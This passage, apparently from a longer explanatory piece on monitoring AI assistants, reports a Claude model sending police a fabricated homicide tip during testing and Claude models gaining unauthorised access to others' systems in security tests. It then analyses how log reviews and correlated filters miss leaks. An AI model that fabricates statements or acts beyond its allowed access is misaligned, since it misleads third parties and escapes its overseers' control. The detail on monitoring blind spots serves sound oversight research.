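On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description, although the site gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

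The model made up the homicide tip and revealed nobody's sensitive data, so this was not a data leak, but the delay is relevant to monitoring. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October.

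The police had not known about the tip until then. They found it marked as spam in the website's records and said it had never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes this and other unintended actions on real websites and says they had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

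A log review can also miss events because it leaves out some of the logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and this set contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic came across the set in August while preparing files for METR, which evaluates AI models.

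Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

All of these events happened in Anthropic's own tests, so they don't show how quickly companies detect problems in products that customers use. But keeping logs was not enough in these cases, and it won't be enough elsewhere if people search the logs months late or search only some of them.

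The harm from a delay depends on how often the leak repeats. An attacker who took 5,000 records a month, as in the earlier example, would have 12,000 after 72 days. If an alert led the hospital to suspend the account within a day, the attacker would have about 170. If the assistant instead leaks by accident ten times a month, a 72-day delay means about 24 leaks before anyone starts looking for the cause.

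### What monitoring costs in privacy

Reviewers checking the hospital's 1,010 monthly alerts have to read about 1,000 conversations in which nothing went wrong. Patients in these conversations may have described symptoms they have told nobody else about. On Nissenbaum's account of privacy, passing such a conversation to a security analyst could itself break the norms of medical care. The hospital would need to decide who may review conversations and tell patients about it.

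Storing conversations also creates another copy of the patients' data, which anyone who breaks into the log could read. The hospital would need access controls for the log as well as for the records database, and a date for deleting old entries. The log of emergency access is less intrusive because it needs to record only the doctor, the patient, the time and the stated reason.

Some organisations forbid their model's supplier from keeping any conversations. The supplier can still run a filter or raise an alert during a conversation, but it can't search past conversations for a problem discovered later. If the hospital makes such an agreement, it has to keep its own log or give up log reviews.

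One way to analyse use while protecting privacy is to remove identifying details first:

1. A detector replaces names, addresses, account numbers and similar details with labels. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is small enough to run on a laptop, so the hospital could do this before the text leaves its own computers.
2. A language model reads the redacted conversation. It looks for private details that fixed patterns miss, such as a remark about someone's health, and considers whether the details could identify a person in combination.
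3. The model scores the conversation for how sensitive the details are, how easily someone could identify the person, and how far the conversation exposes them.
4. Analysts receive totals for each kind of problem and open the original conversation only if its score is high.

None of the Privacy Filter's eight categories covers diagnoses, so it leaves them in the text. This is partly an advantage for the hospital, because a reviewer could read that a person has HIV and recognise a possible leak without learning the person's name. But the filter gives every private individual the same label, so the reviewer couldn't tell whether the assistant was telling a patient about himself or about a neighbour. The hospital would need labels that distinguish the user from other people.

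The method also depends on how much the detector misses. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, and that redacting text with it does not guarantee anonymity. They recommend keeping human reviewers for highly sensitive material, so people would still have to read some private conversations.

Even the best monitoring cannot undo a disclosure. A hospital can make a leaked password useless by changing it within minutes, but it cannot change a patient's diagnosis. Once a neighbour has read the diagnosis, the hospital can only tell the patient, ask the neighbour not to pass it on, and prevent a repeat.

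### When two layers miss the same leak

Combining safeguards seems to multiply their strength. If the assistant leaks data in 10 of a million conversations a month and a filter misses 5% of leaks, one leak should get through every two months on average. A second filter that also misses 5% should reduce that to one every 40 months.

The probability that both filters miss a leak is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

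The last term equals the second filter's ordinary miss rate only if the two filters fail independently. If both use the same method, a leak that passes one will probably pass the other. If the filters are identical, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and an average of one leak every two months still gets through.

The same problem affects the detector used in testing and the one used after launch. Suppose that 80% of the assistant's potential leaks are copied text and 20% are paraphrases. Suppose also that both detectors catch 99% of the copied text but only 20% of the paraphrases, and that within each group one detector's errors are independent of the other's. Each detector then misses about 17% of all leaks.

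Multiplying the miss rates would suggest that 2.8% of leaks pass both. The correct calculation treats the two groups separately:

0.8 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 12.8%.

More than four times as many leaks get through as the simple multiplication predicts, and nearly all of them are paraphrases.

If the developer repairs every fault that the test detector finds before launch, the assistant becomes safer, but the live detector becomes less effective on the leaks that remain. Almost all of these are paraphrases rather than copies, and the detector catches only 24% of them. If the hospital still assumes a catch rate of 83%, it will calculate from a month without true alerts that the leak rate is at most 3.6 in a million. The correct catch rate gives a limit of 12.6 in a million.

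*Contextual Candour* (2026) provides some evidence of this overlap. It studied models that had to decide how much to reveal from documents of mixed sensitivity, depending on the user's role. With instructions alone, Qwen 2.5 14B leaked in 46.5% of cases. The rate fell to 33.8% when Qwen checked its own answers in a second pass, and to 10.4% when GPT-5.1 checked them instead. GPT-5.1 is also a stronger model, so not all of the difference between the two checks is due to Qwen repeating its own mistakes.

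Different kinds of safeguard can also overlap. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) found that, on its test set, a model's safety training added no measurable protection beyond a simple text filter. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) found that a model's outputs can carry information about a secret number even after a filter has removed copies and near-copies, so any two detectors that search for matching text would both miss such leaks.

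Safeguards are more likely to fail independently if they rely on different information. A permission check uses the user's identity and the record requested, so its result does not depend on whether the assistant would quote a diagnosis or paraphrase it. A permission check and a filter can still share a weakness if both get the user's identity from the same login system. If that system mistakes one user for another, the database opens the wrong record, and a filter that checks the answer against the mistaken identity's permissions lets it through.

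The hospital can measure how often all its detectors miss the same leak by planting leaks of all six forms, running them through every detector, and counting how many go undetected. Multiplying the detectors' separate miss rates is easier, but the result may be several times too low.
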